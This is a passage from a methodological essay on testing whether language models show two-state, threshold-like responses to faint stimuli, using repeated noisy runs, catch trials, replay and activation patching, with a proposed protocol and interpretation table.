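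With smaller noise, the stimulus must also be set closer to the threshold. At a noise of 0.0125, a stimulus that is 0.025 too strong produces a hit on 98% of runs, which leaves few unseen runs to compare. The experimenter therefore has to readjust the stimulus each time the noise is reduced. The contrast of a picture or the strength of an injected concept can be adjusted finely enough, but the number of clues in a text can only change by whole clues. Rounding in the computer also limits how small the noise can usefully be.

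Because a feedforward network without expert routing computes a continuous function, a complete test would always find a steep rise rather than a true jump. An experimenter can still learn how far the network amplifies a small disturbance, and whether some layers amplify it much more than others. But a steep curve doesn't establish that the network has the competition and feedback that Rahbar lists among the requirements for ignition.

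### Looking at the runs without sorting them

The spread of the unsorted runs captures only part of their distribution, so a fuller analysis compares statistical models of the whole distribution, as Sergent and colleagues did with their listeners' data. The simpler tests that did badly on van Rooyen's simulated language-model data did no better on simulated brain recordings. The test for more than one hump detected none of 200 two-state datasets, and comparing one bell curve with two wrongly indicated two states in 90 of 100 graded datasets. The peak in variance near the threshold, which Sergent and colleagues treated as a sign of two states, appeared in none of 50 datasets simulated from a fitted two-state model.

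Experimenters have to try their test on simulated data that resemble their own. Repeated noisy runs of one stimulus are simpler to analyse than the pooled texts that produced false two-state results, because the stimulus threshold doesn't differ from item to item. If the distribution does have two humps, the distance between them should stay the same as the noise shrinks.

How the experimenter reduces thousands of activations to one number also matters. A common choice is a classifier trained on very strong stimuli and on no stimulus at all. Van Rooyen notes that this classifier is then applied to faint stimuli that were not in its training data. Nobody has tested whether this step can hide two states or create the appearance of them. Using the classifier's probabilities is an avoidable error. They follow an S-shaped curve, so scores of −5 and 5 become 0.007 and 0.993, and a single broad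 hump of scores can turn into two clusters at the ends of the scale. The raw score doesn't have this problem. Repeating the analysis with a second measure, such as activity along the concept's J-space direction, is also worthwhile.

### Catch trials and early layers

Fahrenfort and colleagues had too few false alarms to analyse, especially under the strict criterion. In a network, matching catch trials with the same seeds are easy to run, and they can test the internal response as well as the report. If the response enters its high state equally often with and without the stimulus, the noise alone can explain that state.

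Comparing the unseen runs with catch trials also shows how much of the stimulus remains in the unseen runs. In the simplest two-state account, an unseen run is identical to a run without a stimulus. But van Rooyen points out that stimuli people report as unseen still evoke activity that grows with stimulus strength, and none of the two-state models in that study allows for this. A network could likewise carry a weak trace of the stimulus on unseen runs and still have two states. The trace would be evidence against two states only if it blended smoothly into the responses on seen runs.

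Early layers, where Dehaene and Naccache expect a gradual response, provide another control. Van Rooyen's planned experiment therefore measures how much better the two-state model does in layers 23 to 57 of a 64-layer network than in the early layers. Two clusters already present in the first few layers are more likely to come from the stimulus or the type of noise. Layers before the one where the noise enters must give identical responses on every run with the same text, so any difference there indicates a programming error or uncontrolled rounding.

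Layers close to the output raise the opposite problem, since they may split into two groups just because the model is about to write "yes" or "no". Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Stockart and colleagues describe experiments in which people see the stimuli without reporting them, and researchers infer perception from involuntary eye movements or the strength of the stimulus. If a difference between seen and unseen disappears in such an experiment, researchers usually attribute the difference to the report. But the measurement may have been too insensitive to detect it.

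In a decoder-only transformer, putting the question after the passage solves part of this problem. Later words can't change the activations at the passage, so a difference found there can't come from preparing to answer that particular question. If the runs differ only at the last position before the answer, the difference may just reflect the answer the model is about to give.

### Why seeds are not participants

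*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which sets out standards for psychological research on language models, warns against treating runs of the same network as separate participants, because the answers all come from the same weights and training history. An experimenter can run a network with 10,000 seeds overnight, but counting those runs as 10,000 people inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

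Treating runs as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, by an amount that depends on how much the stimuli differ. Suppose an experiment uses 20 concepts with 500 seeds each. The average response varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 1, and runs of the same concept vary with a standard deviation of 2. For conclusions about other concepts, the standard error of the overall average is about 0.22. Treating all 10,000 runs as independent gives 0.022, which is ten times too small. With 5,000 seeds per concept, the correct standard error is still about 0.22, but the mistaken one falls to 0.007.

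Errors of this kind can be serious. Van Rooyen cites Schütt and colleagues, who simulated studies that compare brain responses with models. Analyses that allowed for chance differences between participants but not between stimuli rejected a true null hypothesis in up to 60% of cases.

Running more seeds helps measure how this network responds to this stimulus, but the experimenter needs more networks, such as the 60 copies of RTNet, to draw conclusions about other networks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that because runs are easy to produce, researchers can try many prompts and settings until one gives a striking result. It recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons in advance and disclosing every variant, including abandoned ones.

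### Replaying a run

The analysis so far resembles what neuroscientists do, with better measurements. But an experimenter who saved the seeds and kept the batch fixed can also replay any run and change one thing at a time.

For example, the experimenter could replay a seen run with noise in only the first ten layers, then in the first twenty, and so on. The point from which the answer stays "yes" shows how early in the network the noise settled the outcome. The experimenter could also do the noise check on a single run by replaying the same random numbers at half their size.

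The experimenter could also blend the noise from an unseen run with the noise from a seen run, moving in small steps from only the first to only the second. The stimulus stays the same, but the report has to switch from unseen to seen at some point. If the internal response rises steadily across the steps, the system is graded along that path. If the response stays low, rises within a few steps and then stays high, the system amplifies small differences near the threshold.

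### Copying activity between runs

Replay shows when the outcome was settled. To find out which activity settled it, the experimenter can copy part of the activity from a seen run into an unseen one and check whether the report changes. Researchers call this activation patching. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual version, which requires two different inputs, a place in the network to patch, and a measure of the result. In a threshold experiment, the two runs can have the same input and differ only in their noise, so the copied activity carries fewer unrelated differences.

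Copying h from a seen run into an unseen one changes the reports of the graded and two-state toy systems, but not those of the random reporter. Both checks are needed because copying can show that an internal response matters to the report, while the noise check shows whether that response has two states.

A copy can also be too complete to be informative. If the experimenter copies all the activations at one layer, at every position, and no noise enters afterwards, the rest of the forward pass must match the run that supplied them, so the report will change simply because of how the network is built. It is more informative to copy only part of the activations, such as a single direction, a few attention heads or the positions of the passage.

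In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) copied activity between runs of the same prompt in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The study is about false statements, not detection, but its design is close to what a threshold experiment would need. Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts, such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". For 27 prompts, at least two answers were correct and at least two were false. The runs usually diverged after the model had written one token.

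Akarlar then copied the activations at one layer from one run into another, just after the first token, and let the model continue. Each test used 24 trials from eight prompts. At the best layer for each direction, copying from a correct run into a false one produced a correct answer on 33.3% of trials, and copying from a false run into a correct one produced a false answer on 87.5%. Akarlar concludes from this difference that false answers are a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

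For changes from false to correct, the study included three controls:

| What Akarlar did | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Copied from a correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% |
| Copied from a correct run of a different prompt | 12.5% |
| Copied from another false run of the same prompt | 12.5% |
| Sampled a new answer without copying | 10.4% |

These are the right controls to use, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 33.3% comes from the best of 28 layers, and the average over all layers was 16.0%. The difference from the different-prompt control was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Two of the tests used the same layer and step but gave 29.2% and 12.5%, which shows how unstable a rate from 24 trials can be.

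The 87.5% figure needs its own control. When Akarlar sampled new answers to these prompts, about nine in ten were not correct, so false answers may be common even without copying. A fair comparison would restart the correct runs from their first token without copying anything, and count how many turn false. Without that count, the difference between the two directions could reflect how often the model is wrong rather than how stable its errors are.

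*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) shows how large an effect copying activations from an unrelated question can have. The experiment used 42 questions about cause and effect that a language model had answered wrongly with "yes" or "no". Copying the final position's activations from a question the model had answered correctly fixed 57.1% of the answers, while copying them from a random question fixed 31.0%. With only two possible answers, almost any disturbance will sometimes produce the right one. The copying also took place in the last layer, where the activations may carry little more than the answer the model is about to give.

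The effect of copying a component may also depend on the rest of the network. Suppose a model reports a goat only if one component signals that something is present and another identifies it as a goat. If both are inactive on an unseen run, copying either one alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. If one is already active, copying the other changes the report and seems to account for the whole difference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that the usual measure of a component's importance includes such interactions. In a much-studied circuit of GPT-2, an older language model, these interactions hid some components and made others look too important.

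Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interactions grow with the distance between the original and the copied activations, and are negligible where the network behaves almost linearly between the two. Copying is therefore hardest to interpret in the most interesting case, a two-state system, because the seen and unseen runs stay far apart however small the noise is. In a graded system with little noise, the runs lie close together. Testing components in groups as well as individually reduces the risk of missing an interaction.

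### What a changed report leaves open

If copying a small part of the activity turns an unseen run into a seen one, and the controls do not, that activity is a cause of the report. This result is stronger evidence than a difference between averages, which could also come from a side effect of the noise, but it is weaker than evidence of access.

First, the copy may have changed only the criterion. Activity that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" would turn misses into hits without adding any information about the stimulus. The experimenter can test for this by making the same copy in a catch trial and asking about a concept absent from both runs. If "yes" becomes more common there too, a looser criterion explains at least part of the effect.

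Access involves more uses of information than report. After copying the activity from a run that detected a goat, the experimenter can ask how many legs the animal has, or tell the model to choose a suitable food for it. If the copy changes only the answer to "Did you notice an animal?", it may have affected only a route to that answer. If it also improves answers to questions that the experimenter did not use to find the activity, the information is more widely available.

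Even then, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns, replacing a whole internal state can transfer its meaning together with information about the context and about how far the computation has progressed. A damaged model can also change its answer, so the paper checks whether the copy produces the specific result that the other run would lead to. In the goat example, a copy from a run about a goat should make the model report a goat, and a copy from a run about a duck should make it report a duck.

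### A protocol and what its results permit

An experiment on a language model could combine these checks as follows.

1. Choose at least 20 concepts. For each, use a stimulus whose strength can change in small steps, and put the question after it.
2. Set the noise on separate stimuli, by matching human consistency. Then adjust each test stimulus until the logits for "yes" and "no" are nearly equal.
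3. Before the main runs, write down the layers, the measure of the internal response, the criterion and the main comparison. Try the analysis on simulated graded and two-state data.
4. Run each stimulus with 400 seeds, and run the same seeds without the stimulus. Save the seeds and read the reports from the logits.
5. Examine the unsorted responses first, in early and later layers. Then subtract the unseen average from the seen average for each concept, and repeat this with a stricter and a looser criterion.
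6. Halve the noise several times, readjusting the stimulus each time.
7. Copy small parts of the activity between seen and unseen runs in both directions. As controls, copy from another run with the same outcome, from a run about a different concept and from a catch trial, and also restart runs without copying anything.
8. Repeat the successful copies with questions that require the model to use the concept.
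9. Calculate the uncertainty across concepts, counting each concept once.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Every run gives the same report | The stimulus is not at the threshold, or the noise is too small. There is nothing to compare. |
| The reports vary, but the measured response does not differ between seen and unseen runs | The measured response does not explain the reports. The stimulus may or may not have been accessed. |
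| The difference shrinks in proportion to the noise | The measured response is graded over the range tested. The network may still have access to the information. |
| The difference stays the same in later layers but shrinks in early ones | The later layers turn small disturbances into one of two outcomes, as ignition would. Any smooth rise is narrower than the smallest noise tested. |
| The difference stays the same in early layers too | The split begins before the supposed workspace, and may come from the type of noise or from expert routing. |
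| Catch trials reach the high state as often as trials with the stimulus | The noise can produce the high state without the stimulus, so reaching it is not evidence of detection. |
| Copying changes the report, but the controls change it as often | The report is sensitive to disturbance. The copied activity has no special role that the test can detect. |
| Copying changes the report more than the controls do, but not other uses of the concept | The copied activity helps to cause the report. The test has not shown wider access. |
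| Copying changes the report and other uses, and the content matches the run it came from | The copied activity makes the concept available for report and reasoning in this network, under this noise. |
| Copying passes that test and the difference also stays the same as the noise shrinks | In this network, access to concepts of this kind depends on a response that behaves as if it had two states near the threshold. |
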